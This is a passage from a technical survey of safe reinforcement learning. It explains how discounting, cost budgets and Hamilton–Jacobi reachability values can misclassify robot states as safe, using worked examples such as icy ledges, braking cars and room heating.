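The training method updates the policy in the direction that most improves the task reward, or as close to it as a condition meant to keep the constraint satisfied allows. Mestres and colleagues constrained the cumulative cost because a constraint on the probability of a completely safe run tended to stall learning, possibly due to how little feedback it gives. They also smoothed the cost so that the agent does better by keeping away from the boundary. In simulation, the humanoid learned to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres and to crawl with its base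 and head no higher than 0.2 metres, whereas ordinary training on the same rewards broke both limits.

On the squatting task, the method was safer than two standard CMDP algorithms. It earned more reward than one of them and about as much as the other. Ordinary training with a safety penalty did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task. The policies also worked on a real humanoid and a small drone, which avoided obstacles flying towards it. The experiments did not meet the theorems' conditions on the number of sample runs and the size of the updates, and the robots were safer than the theorems guarantee. The results are therefore better evidence for the training method than for the probability bound.

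Curi and colleagues obtain a guarantee over a fixed number of steps, K, in a different way. They require the expected future cost to fall by a certain amount at every step while the agent is in a safe state. If the expected cost after the next step is low enough, this limits the chance of leaving the safe states within K steps. They keep K finite because unbounded noise, such as a Gaussian disturbance, can eventually push a system out of any bounded region.

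### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The strongest fixes limit the damage in every run instead of the average across runs. Castellano and colleagues require that, with probability one, an agent takes at most M units of damage in its lifetime. They add the remaining budget K to the state, starting at M and falling by 1 with each unit of damage. Keeping K from dropping below zero is a zero-budget problem on a larger set of states, so their method for learning which actions are unsafe applies again. They discount the reward but not the damage. A unit of damage at step 10,000 therefore uses as much of the budget as one at step 0, and no policy that meets the constraint can keep taking damage forever.

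This makes the problem larger, since the agent has to learn which actions are safe for each value of K. But the best action then depends only on the current state and on what has happened in the run so far. Haviv finds that constraints on averages conflict with Bellman's principle in a way that constraints on individual runs do not.

A discounted budget needs a different update. Wachi and colleagues give the remaining budget η the rule

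η_next = (η − c)/γ,

with η = d at the start. The division by γ expresses what is left in the units of the next step, and it makes any unspent budget grow. With γ = 0.99 and d = 1, an agent that has been safe for 459 steps has a remaining budget of 100.8. Being unsafe at every step forever costs 100 from that point on, so the agent can afford it. An almost-sure budget on the discounted cost, which requires every run to stay within d with probability one, therefore removes the averaging over runs but not the late violations.

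The same goes for *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which requires the discounted cost of a run to stay within d with probability at least 1−δ. The policy that turns unsafe after 459 steps has a discounted cost of 0.992 in every run, so it satisfies this constraint even with δ = 0. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a state as safe for a given budget if the smallest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from that state does not exceed the budget. With a budget of zero and costs only in the failure set, these states form the safe set, provided some policy achieves the smallest cost. With a positive budget, they can also include states from which failure is certain but distant.

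Costs over a fixed number of steps do not need to be discounted. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) adds information about the past to the state, so that the constraint depends only on the final state. This turns the exact chance constraint into a CMDP without the union bound. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead starts from an undiscounted budget on expected cost. Because such a budget does not make each action safe, the method limits the cost of the next action based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the current circumstances.

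An anytime constraint requires the cost so far to stay within the budget at every step of every run. If costs are nonnegative, the running total never falls, so this is equivalent to an almost-sure limit on the final total. The two differ when a later step can offset an earlier cost. Suppose a robot's battery holds 2 units of charge, and its route uses 3 units before reaching a charger that restores 3. The net use is zero, so the route satisfies a limit on the final total, but an anytime constraint rules it out because the robot runs out of power on the way. An anytime constraint also holds no matter when the episode ends, so the designer does not need to know the distribution of T. However, the discounted running total never exceeds 0.992 for the policy that turns unsafe after 459 steps, so an anytime constraint has to use undiscounted costs to exclude that policy.

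## Reachability analysis without discounting

A cost budget limits a sum of costs, which usually needs a discount to stay finite over infinitely many steps. Reachability analysis instead scores a run by its worst moment, the minimum of a bounded quantity. This minimum is finite however long the run lasts, so it needs no discount, and a fall at step 10,000 counts as much as a fall now.

### The worst moment of a run

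The margin ℓ(s) measures how far a state is from failure, for example in metres from the rim. It is positive outside the failure set and negative inside. (Some papers reverse the sign.) In a system without randomness, the safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent starts in s and acts as well as possible:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t).

If V(s) is positive, some policy avoids failure forever, so s is in the safe set. If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually fails. The value can also be zero without failure, as when a robot creeps ever closer to the rim but never reaches it. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, count states with a value of zero as unsafe.

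The worst moment of a run is either now or later. The agent cannot change the current margin, so its best action is the one that leads to the next state s′ with the highest value. This gives the undiscounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}, with the maximum over actions.

Suppose a ledge has four spots, 1 to 4 metres from the rim, and spot 0 is the ground below, with a margin of −1. Spots 1 and 2 are icy and slope towards the rim, so a robot there slides down one spot whatever it does. On spots 3 and 4 it can stay or move to a neighbouring spot. Value iteration starts from V = ℓ and applies the equation repeatedly.

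| | Spot 0 | Spot 1 | Spot 2 | Spot 3 | Spot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (V = ℓ) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After round 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After round 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

Further rounds do not change the estimates. Spot 2 is two metres from the rim, but a robot there can no longer avoid failure, so a robot on spot 3 must not step onto it. After k rounds, the estimate is the best achievable minimum over only the next k steps. Stopping too early is therefore dangerous, since spot 2 still looks safe after one round.

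The designer's choice of margin affects the size of V but, with finitely many states, not its sign. A margin of +1 or −1 reduces V to a yes-or-no label, much like the one in Castellano and Min's binary Bellman equation.

### Disturbances and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

For worst-case safety, an imaginary opponent picks a disturbance d after seeing the agent's action:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions of min over d of V(s′)}.

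Suppose a gust can push the robot one spot towards the rim after each move. From spot 3, the robot can step to spot 4, and the gust can at worst blow it back to 3. Both spots are still safe, though V(4) falls from 4 to 3. If the gust can push it two spots, the robot can end up on the ice from any spot, and every value becomes −1.

The continuous-time version is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. If the state x changes at a rate f(x, u, d) under control u and disturbance d, then over an infinite horizon

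min{ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of min over d of ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d)} = 0.

If the worst moment is now, V equals the current margin. If it is still to come, V stays constant as long as both sides play optimally. V can have kinks where its gradient ∇V does not exist, so the theory uses generalised solutions called viscosity solutions.

A car is x metres from a wall, travelling towards it at v metres per second, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its safety value is V = x − v²/10, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the margin is 30 but V is −10, so the car will crash. During full braking, x and v²/10 both fall at a rate of v, so V stays constant, as the equation requires. If ice might reduce the braking to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 67 metres to be safe, rather than 40.

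### Why value iteration has to start from the margin

The undiscounted update is not a contraction. Akametalu and colleagues show this with constant functions. If c is lower than every margin, then min{ℓ(s), c} = c, so the constant function c solves the equation. On the icy ledge, −5 everywhere and −6 everywhere are both solutions, and the update leaves both unchanged, so they never get closer together. Such constants also solve the infinite-horizon Hamilton–Jacobi equation, since their gradient is zero. The standard method avoids them by fixing V = ℓ at some final time, working backwards, and letting the final time tend to infinity.

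Other false solutions are less obvious. If spots 3 and 4 have a value of −0.5 and the rest have −1, every equation holds, even though the robot could stand on spot 3 forever. Because the robot can stay there, the value of spot 3 depends on itself, so its equation can hold even when the value is too low.

These false solutions can label a safe state as lost, but not a lost state as safe. Every solution lies at or below ℓ, and the update preserves order, so every solution also lies at or below every iterate of value iteration started from ℓ. The iterates converge to the true V here, so V is the largest solution.

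Value iteration works from any starting guess at or above the true V. Since V is unknown, ℓ is the natural choice. Value iteration can get stuck if the guess is too low, so an engineer cannot safely reuse the solution of a similar problem. For example, if ice covered the whole ledge, every value would be −1. If someone then cleared spots 3 and 4, value iteration starting from the old solution would leave every value at −1. A neural network has the same problem, because its initial estimates are arbitrary and some may be too low. Discounting the margin restores the contraction, but it also changes the values.

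### Grids and the number of dimensions

For continuous states, the standard method stores V at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. With 100 points per dimension, the grid for the car's distance and speed has 10,000 values. A car that can also steer has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, so its grid has 100 million. A six-dimensional grid has a trillion values, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and the grid for a drone with twelve state variables would have 10²⁴.

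*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) described problems with about five dimensions as intractable. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six. Researchers are still working to speed up the computation, for example with the GPU solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), but at this resolution each extra dimension multiplies the work by at least 100.

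The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) covers several ways to reduce the exponential growth. Chen and Tomlin's method reconstructs the exact solution when the system splits into parts that do not affect each other. Two three-dimensional parts then need 2 million grid values instead of a trillion. Learned approximations can handle many more dimensions, and the survey by Ganai and colleagues lists one with 112, based on lidar readings. But most of the model-free learned methods in its table assume deterministic dynamics, and the survey lists checking that approximations preserve the safety guarantee as a remaining challenge.

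### The probability of staying safe

The worst-case value is the same whether a failure is certain or has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Suppose the robot on the two-track ledge catches itself half the time when it tips, and otherwise falls. The tipping state has the same worst-case value as if the fall were certain, although the robot has a 50% chance of surviving forever if it keeps to the inner track after catching itself.

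Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, compute the highest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. They give each step a 1 if the state is safe and a 0 if not, and multiply these numbers over the run. The product is 1 only if every step is safe, so its expected value is the probability of a safe run. With u_k(s) for the best probability of staying safe now and for k further steps,

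u₀(s) = 1 and u_{k+1}(s) = max E[u_k(s′)] outside the failure set, and u_k(s) = 0 inside it.

Choosing the maximising action at each step gives what they call a maximally safe policy. They test the method on two rooms sharing a heating system that can heat only one at a time. Both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours while it is 6 °C outside. A command to change the heating works 80% of the time, does nothing 10% of the time and has the wrong effect 10% of the time. From the best starting temperatures, the policy succeeds with at least 97% probability.

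A high probability of staying safe for ten hours implies little about safety over an infinite horizon. If the highest achievable probability of staying in range for ten hours were 97%, the probability of doing so for thirty days would be at most 0.97⁷², or about 11%. Because the model's temperature noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, the rooms eventually leave the range with probability one under any policy.

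For a fixed policy, u_k decreases with k towards u, the probability of staying safe forever. The Bellman equation for u can have many solutions, but Tkachev and Abate show that u is the largest one that does not exceed 1, so the iteration should start from 1. For the robot that can catch itself and otherwise uses the inner track, any number c for the ledge and c/2 for tipping satisfy the equation. Starting from 1 gives the correct values, 1 for the ledge and 0.5 for tipping.

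Even with the right initial estimates, it can be hard to know when to stop iterating. If the robot always takes the outer track, it eventually falls with probability one. Yet after two rounds, the estimated probability of staying safe when the robot starts at the ledge is 0.995, and no estimate changed by more than 0.005 in the second round. An algorithm that stops when the changes fall below 0.01 would report near-certain safety.

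Interval iteration guards against this by running a second calculation from the opposite bound, here 0, and stopping only when the two agree. But if the robot can choose the inner track, the estimates for the ledge stay at 0 and 1 forever. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the same problem for the probability of reaching a goal. The cause is an end component, a group of states in which the agent can remain forever. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) gives an example in which a two-state end component allows false solutions that assign the start state any probability above 0.5. It removes such components to make the solution unique.

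For safety problems with finitely many states, the designer can find the safe set from the list of possible transitions, set u = 1 there, and solve for the remaining states. The remaining states contain no end component outside the failure set, because any such component would belong to the safe set. In the example, this sets u = 1 at the ledge and leaves 0.5 as the only solution for tipping.

Tkachev and Abate do something similar for continuous states without actions. They remove a small neighbourhood of the states that are certain to stay safe and solve the equation on the rest, where the solution is unique. The error in the failure probability is at most the highest probability of failing from any state in the neighbourhood.

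The chance of ever failing can be bounded using a nonnegative function g that is zero on the perfectly safe states and whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next while g is below some level δ. From a starting state s, the probability that g ever reaches δ is then at most g(s)/δ. If g is at least δ everywhere in the failure set, a system that starts with g at 1% of δ has at most a 1% chance of ever failing. This guarantee covers the system's whole lifetime without discounting, but finding a suitable g is difficult.

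*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* corrects an earlier claim by noting that, when there are actions to choose, the equation can have false solutions even if the true answer is trivial. This can happen when the dynamics are not continuous.

### Learning an undiscounted probability

Thresholds can make learning unstable even when the failure probabilities are exact. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the undiscounted failure probability in every state and require a deterministic policy. In their example, the limit is 0.85 and the agent chooses between going right and going left, which ends the run sooner but is riskier. If the current policy goes right, a single move left followed by that policy has a failure probability of 0.82, so the algorithm switches to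 going left. Always going left has a failure probability of 0.89, so the algorithm switches back, and it alternates forever.

To fix this instability, Lee and colleagues calculate failure probabilities for one step, then two, and so on, and rule out any action whose probability exceeded the limit at a shorter horizon. The instability comes from applying a threshold to one action at a time, and a discounted failure probability can produce it too.

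A more basic obstacle is that the agent usually has to learn the transition probabilities from samples. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They consider algorithms that are guaranteed, with high probability, to find a policy within a chosen error ε of the best one, using a number of samples that depends only on ε, the confidence level, and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that such an algorithm exists for a requirement exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a run meets it. One therefore exists for "stay safe for 100 steps" but not for "never enter the failure set".

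To see why, suppose a robot must choose between two tracks that look the same. Each step has a small probability p of taking it to a safe platform where it can stay forever if it is on the first track, or of making it fall if it is on the second. Otherwise the robot stays where it is, so the second track eventually leads to a fall with probability one, while the first never does. Until the robot sees one of these transitions, it can only guess which track is safe. To choose correctly with probability at least 1−δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1−p) samples. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no fixed number of samples is enough. The result holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state, and it strengthens the impossibility result of Alur and colleagues.

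Discounting makes the problem learnable by shrinking the difference in failure probability between the two tracks. A robot on the right track never falls and one on the wrong track is certain to fall eventually, but with p at one in a million and γ = 0.99, their discounted failure probabilities are 0 and about 0.0001. An algorithm with an allowed error of 0.01 can choose either track, so it doesn't need to sample the rare transition.

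Yang and colleagues list other workarounds, such as requiring safety only for a limited time or knowing a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses different knowledge. One of the problems it studies is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal while keeping the probability of never entering the failure set at or above q. It assumes that the agent cannot leave the goal or the failure set once it has entered. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the goal, its expected long-run average reward is therefore the probability of reaching the goal. Similarly, with a reward of 1 for each safe step, the expected average is the probability of never failing. The problem becomes a constrained average-reward problem, for which an algorithm already exists.

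Each action in each state needs about B/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can do substantially better. B is an upper bound on the average time the agent takes to settle into states that it will keep revisiting, from any starting state and under any deterministic policy without memory. On the original ledge, where tipping always ends in a fall, a robot on the outer track takes 101 steps on average to hit the ground. With B = 101 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 40,000 samples. If the chance of tipping were one in a million, it would give about 400 million.

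For a discounted CMDP, the corresponding number is 1/((1−γ)³ε²), which the designer can calculate in advance. B, however, depends on the environment, so the designer has to know a bound on it beforehand. In the example with two similar tracks, B is 1/p, and the designer again doesn't know p.

The policies also differ from those of a discounted CMDP. In one of Wagner and colleagues' examples, q is 0.9 and the agent can either wait forever or gamble, which leads to the goal or to failure with equal probability. The best policy decides at the start, gambling with probability 20% and otherwise waiting forever. A policy that gambles with a fixed positive probability at every step will eventually gamble, so its lifetime failure probability is 50%. The undiscounted constraint rules out that policy, but a discounted budget can allow it.

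The learned policy may miss the safety level by up to ε, so with q = 1 and ε = 0.01 its lifetime failure probability can reach 1%. If no bound on B is available, Wagner and colleagues suggest rerunning the algorithm with more samples, a larger assumed B and a smaller ε each time. The violation then tends to zero with probability one, but there is no guaranteed limit on its size after any given number of samples.

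## The discounted safety Bellman equation

*Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy et al., 2019) removes the false solutions of the undiscounted safety equation by adding a discount factor γ. The discounted equation follows from interpreting γ as the probability that the episode continues.

Take a system without randomness. With probability 1−γ the episode ends at the current step, so the worst margin that counts is the current one, ℓ(s). With probability γ it continues, and the worst margin is either the current one or one still to come. Weighting the two cases gives

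V(s) = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

with the maximum over actions. For worst-case safety, the agent's maximum is followed by an opponent's minimum over disturbances, as before. Call the solution V_γ, to distinguish it from the undiscounted safety value V.

On the icy ledge, where a robot can stand still only on spots 3 and 4, the values are:

| | Spot 0 | Spot 1 | Spot 2 | Spot 3 | Spot 4 |
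|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| γ = 0.9 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.52 | 3 | 4 |
| γ = 0.7 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.32 | 3 | 4 |

At γ = 0.9, every value has the correct sign. At γ = 0.7, the value at spot 2 is positive, even though a robot there will be on the ground in two steps.

### Contraction and Q-learning

If two guesses at the values differ by at most d in every state, their maxima over actions also differ by at most d, as with the ordinary Bellman equation. Taking the minimum of each maximum with the same ℓ(s) cannot increase the difference: it stays the same if both maxima are below ℓ(s), shrinks if ℓ(s) lies between them, and becomes zero if both are above. The term (1−γ)ℓ(s) cancels, and multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γd. The update is therefore a contraction with factor γ, so value iteration converges to the unique solution from any starting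 guess.

The discounted update therefore corrects a guess of −5 everywhere on the icy ledge, which the undiscounted update would never change. At γ = 0.9, the estimate for spot 3 turns positive after 8 rounds and reaches its correct value of 3 after 22.

The same target works for learning from experience. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[(1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max Q(s′, a′)} − Q(s, a)],

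where α is the step size and the maximum is over the next action a′. Only the target differs from ordinary Q-learning, so an engineer can adapt an existing program by changing little more than one line.

Fisac and colleagues checked values learned this way against analytic and numerical solutions. They also used value learning and policy gradients to learn safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, a grid for the largest system would have 10³⁶ points. Grid methods cannot handle a system that large, so there is no grid solution to check the learned results against.

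### An average inside a minimum

V_γ equals the expected worst margin up to the geometric horizon T if the margin never rises during the run. Otherwise, V_γ can be higher.

Suppose the margins of a run are 0.5, 1 and then −1 forever, with γ = 0.5. The value is −1 from the third state on. In the second state it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and in the first it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × min{0.5, 0} = 0.25.

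With probability 0.75, the episode ends at the first or second step, and the worst margin is 0.5. With probability 0.25, it reaches the failure, and the worst margin is −1. Computed directly, the expected worst margin is therefore 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125, half the value that the equation gives.

The discrepancy comes from episodes that end at the second step. Their worst margin is the earlier 0.5, since the later margin is 1. But the equation averages that 1 with the −1 of longer episodes before taking the minimum with 0.5. The minimum of an average is never below the average of the minimums, so any error makes the state look safer than it is.

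The two values can even have opposite signs. If the first margin is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the equation gives 0.05, while the expected worst margin is −0.175. Computing the expected worst margin exactly would require adding the lowest margin so far to the state, much as some constrained methods add the remaining budget.

### Lost states that look safe

Even the exact expected worst margin would be too optimistic for an infinite-horizon requirement, because it ignores whatever happens after T. The discounted solution V_γ is never below the undiscounted V. The discounted target is a weighted average of ℓ(s) and the undiscounted target min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}. Since the undiscounted target is at most ℓ(s), the average is at least as large as the undiscounted target. Discounted value iteration started from V therefore never lowers the values as it converges to V_γ.

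A negative V_γ therefore proves that failure is unavoidable from a state, but a positive V_γ does not prove that the state is safe. A designer who wants to keep an agent out of danger needs a guarantee that states with positive values are safe.

The size of the error is easiest to see on a chain of states with margin 1 that leads, whatever the agent does, to a failure with margin −1. In the failure state the value is −1. One step before it, the value is (1−γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, and k steps before it,

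V_γ = 1 − 2γ^k.

This is positive once γ^k is below one half. States therefore look safe if they are at least 69 steps from the failure at γ = 0.99, or at least 693 steps at γ = 0.999. In both cases, the episode is more likely than not to end before the failure. At ten steps a second, a robot with γ = 0.99 gets less than seven seconds' warning of a fall it can no longer prevent.

With these margins, V_γ equals 1 − 2F, where F is the discounted failure probability. Treating a positive value as safe therefore means accepting any F below 0.5, a far looser threshold than those in the table of safety critics above. If the margin is a before failure and −b at failure, the threshold is a/(a + b). A designer can tighten it by making the failure margin more negative. Changing that margin from −1 to −9, for example, lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. The table shows how far ahead an inevitable failure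 must be for a state to be treated as safe.

| γ | Failure margin −1 | Failure margin −9 | Failure margin −99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 22 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 230 steps | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 2,302 steps | 4,603 steps |

Without discounting, the choice of margin affected only the size of V in a finite system. With discounting, it also affects the sign, so the designer has to choose the margin and γ together. Suppose every lost state leads to failure within n steps whatever actions are taken, margins never exceed a, and every failure has a margin of −b or lower. Then V_γ is negative in every lost state if γ^n > a/(a + b). For n = 500 and margins of ±1, this condition requires γ to exceed about 0.9986. If the failure margin is −9 instead, γ only has to exceed about 0.9954.

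A deep margin has no drawback in theory, because V_γ stays positive wherever V is. But it raises the same difficulty as a large penalty. Detecting failures 1,000 steps away at γ = 0.99 would require a failure margin of about −23,000 with a margin of 1 elsewhere, and a neural network would have to fit both. With smooth dynamics, there may again be no n that covers every lost state.

When the margin is a physical distance, the error depends on how quickly the agent approaches the failure. The earlier car, 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, has a true safety value of −10 metres. With ten steps a second and positions beyond the wall counted as negative distances, V_γ is about −5 at γ = 0.99, which correctly classifies the car as unsafe. At γ = 0.9 it is about +16, which classifies the car as safe although it will hit the wall in two seconds.

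The bias can also lead the agent to choose a worse action. Suppose a robot can either stand on a narrow shelf, where the margin is 0.1 forever, or walk onto a wide one, where the margin is 1 until the shelf collapses k steps later. At γ = 0.99, the wide shelf has the higher value if k is 80 or more, so a robot that maximises V_γ would walk onto it and eventually fall, even though it could have stayed safe on the narrow one.

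### When the next state is random

When transitions are random, the equation must combine the values of the possible next states. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) put the expected next value inside the minimum and prove that the update for a fixed policy is still a contraction with factor γ. They determine the policy's safe set from the sign of the resulting value as γ tends to 1.

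That reading is reliable for deterministic systems but can classify risky states as safe in stochastic ones. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing at the next step and otherwise stays safe forever, with a margin of +1 when safe and −1 at failure. The expected next value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so V_γ tends to 0.8 as γ → 1, and the state counts as safe. Raising γ doesn't help, because the possible failure is at the next step rather than far in the future.

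A repeated risk can eventually make V_γ negative, though γ may have to be high. On the two-track ledge, a robot that always takes the outer track is certain to fall. With a margin of 1 on the ledge and while tipping, its V_γ is 0.85 at γ = 0.9 and still 0.015 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to −1 as γ tends to 1. For almost-sure safety with finitely many states, a designer can instead use the lowest value among the next states that have positive probability, which assumes the worst possible transition at every step.

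### The minimum discounted reward

A year before the 2019 paper, Akametalu and colleagues found a different way to discount the worst moment. The obvious method, multiplying the margin at step t by γ^t and taking the minimum over the run, shrinks positive margins towards zero. A large margin far in the future can then count as worse than a small one now, and every run that stays safe forever gets a value of 0.

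They avoid this by first subtracting L, the largest value the margin can take. The result is never positive, so discounting moves it up towards zero and makes late moments matter less. Adding L back gives the minimum discounted reward of a run:

Z = L + min over t of γ^t (ℓ(s_t) − L).

For the best policy, Z satisfies

Z(s) = min{ℓ(s), (1−γ)L + γ max Z(s′)}.

The equation of Fisac and colleagues can take the same form, V(s) = min{ℓ(s), (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ max V(s′)}, except that the equation for Z has L in place of ℓ(s) in the second term. Both updates are contractions with factor γ. Since L is at least as large as ℓ(s), Z is never below V_γ and is therefore at least as optimistic.

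V_γ and Z agree on the chain with margins of ±1, but they differ when the margin on the way to the failure is small. If that margin is 0.1, L = 1 and γ = 0.99, then V_γ marks the agent as lost (is negative) when the failure is fewer than 239 steps away, but Z does so only up to 68 steps away. Shallow failures are also detectable from fewer steps away. With a failure margin of −0.1 instead of −1, Z is negative only within the last 9 steps.

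Akametalu and colleagues do not treat zero as the boundary of the safe set. They use Z to enclose the set of lost states between two bounds. The inner bound is the set where Z is at or below zero, since all of those states are lost. The outer bound requires a limit n on how many steps can pass before the worst moment of a run. From a lost state, the margin at that moment is at most zero, so its discounted contribution is at most −Lγ^n. Every lost state therefore has

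Z ≤ L(1 − γ^n),

and any state with a higher Z is certain to be safe.

This turns an optimistic value into a cautious test, but the test becomes stricter as n grows. For n = 100, the threshold is 0.095L at γ = 0.999 and 0.63L at γ = 0.99. For n = 500 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.993L. Since Z never exceeds the current margin, the test would then reject every state whose margin is below 99.3% of the maximum, even if the state is safe.

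They tested the bounds on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line with its acceleration set by the controller. The point had to keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed at or below 3, with an acceleration of at most 2 in either direction. The discount weight fell as e^(−λt), with λ = 0.1 or 0.2 per unit of time, and they assumed that the worst moment came within 2 units. The outer threshold is therefore 0.18L for the smaller λ and 0.33L for the larger. On a grid of 161 by 161 points, the two bounds enclosed the boundary of the known safe set, more tightly for the smaller λ. The test is favourable because the point can brake from its top permitted speed in 1.5 units of time, so any unavoidable failure happens soon.

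The same example tested the contraction. Starting from zero everywhere, value iteration came within 0.0003 of the solution it had found from the standard start, whereas the undiscounted method failed to converge. Discounting therefore makes it safe to start from an old solution. Solving a coarse grid first and starting the fine one from the result cut the time on the finest grid from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. The gains were smaller on a three-dimensional pursuit game, where the coarse start cut the time on the finest grid only from 352 to 351 seconds, but starting from the solution for a less agile evader saved about a quarter of the time.

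Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that neither method gives the exact safe set. They argue that the 2019 paper does not establish that its discounted value has the same meaning as the original, and that the 2018 formulation matches the true set only in the limit of no discounting.

### Why reaching a goal reverses the bias

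A reach-avoid problem asks the agent to reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, derive a discounted equation for it from the same reading of γ. Let m(s) be a second margin, positive inside the target and negative outside. (The paper reverses the signs of both margins.) The equation is

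V(s) = (1−γ) min{ℓ(s), m(s)} + γ min{ℓ(s), max{m(s), max V(s′)}}.

The first term covers an episode that ends now, in which the agent succeeds only if it is already in the target and outside the failure set. In the second term, the agent can also succeed by reaching the target later. The inner maximum can only improve the agent's score, so the value of stopping now never exceeds the value of continuing, and discounting lowers the result. In the safety equation, stopping early instead raises the result because the agent avoids any later failure.

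For example, suppose a robot is k steps from the target on a path where ℓ = 1, with m = −1 before the target and m = 1 inside it. Its value is 2γ^k − 1, the negative of the value on the doomed chain. At γ = 0.99, this value is negative for a safe route of 69 or more steps, so the route is wrongly classified as a failure. The safety equation starts to give doomed states positive values at the same length.

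Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states whose value indicates success grows as γ rises and never includes a state from which success is impossible. Under mild conditions, it approaches the true reach-avoid set as γ tends to 1. A designer can therefore stop at any γ and exclude only some states from which success is possible. With the safety equation, the set of states classified as safe shrinks towards the true safe set as γ rises, so stopping early leaves in states from which failure is unavoidable.

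An agent that reaches its target might arrive in a state from which it must later fail. But if the target is a region where the agent is known to be able to stay safe forever, such as a stable place to stand, a value that indicates success also establishes infinite-horizon safety. This guarantee depends on finding such a region first.

It also depends on exact values. An exact solution would have no false successes, which are cases where the predicted outcome is success but the learned policy fails. In tests with neural networks, the share of false successes was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car with a fixed speed, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars.

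Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and simulate it from the current state before relying on it. If the simulator is accurate, this check rules out false successes, because a successful run reaches the target in finite time and can be simulated in full. A finite simulation cannot show that an agent will stay safe forever unless the simulation ends in a region already known to be safe.

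### Raising γ during training

The bias vanishes only as γ tends to 1, but Hsu and colleagues report that starting at 0.99 made learning extremely slow and the resulting values poor. They did use a fixed 0.9999 in one two-dimensional problem. In several other experiments, they started γ at 0.8 and halved its distance from 1 after each twentieth of training, up to a cap of 0.999999. With this schedule, γ reaches about 0.9998 halfway through training and the cap with a tenth of the training left.

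A low γ makes the early targets depend more on margins the agent has observed and less on the network's estimates. Raising γ then makes the agent account for more distant failures. If this schedule were applied to the safety equation on the doomed chain with margins of ±1, states 4 steps from failure would look safe at the start. By halfway, only states about 3,500 or more steps away would look safe, and at the cap only those about 693,000 or more steps away.

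If the values are exact and the system is finite and deterministic, this order of training also lets the designer finish with γ = 1. The solution at a lower γ is never below the solution at a higher one or the undiscounted V, and the undiscounted update converges to V from any guess at or above it. Learned estimates lack this guarantee because an error can push them below V. Suppose the estimate is too low for a state where the robot can stand still, and the robot can't reach a better state. Each update closes a fraction 1−γ of the gap, so halving the error takes 69 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 693,000 at the cap. At γ = 1, the error never shrinks.

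Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe this as a single parameter coupling stability and accuracy, and their method separates the two. In their humanoid experiments, the discounted baseline raised γ from 0.9 to only 0.99, at which a state 69 steps from certain failure can still look safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) needs no discount because it trains over a bounded period, and exact values spread backwards through that period. Its value then covers every failure within the period equally, but none after it.

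## Formulations that preserve the safe set or reduce the bias

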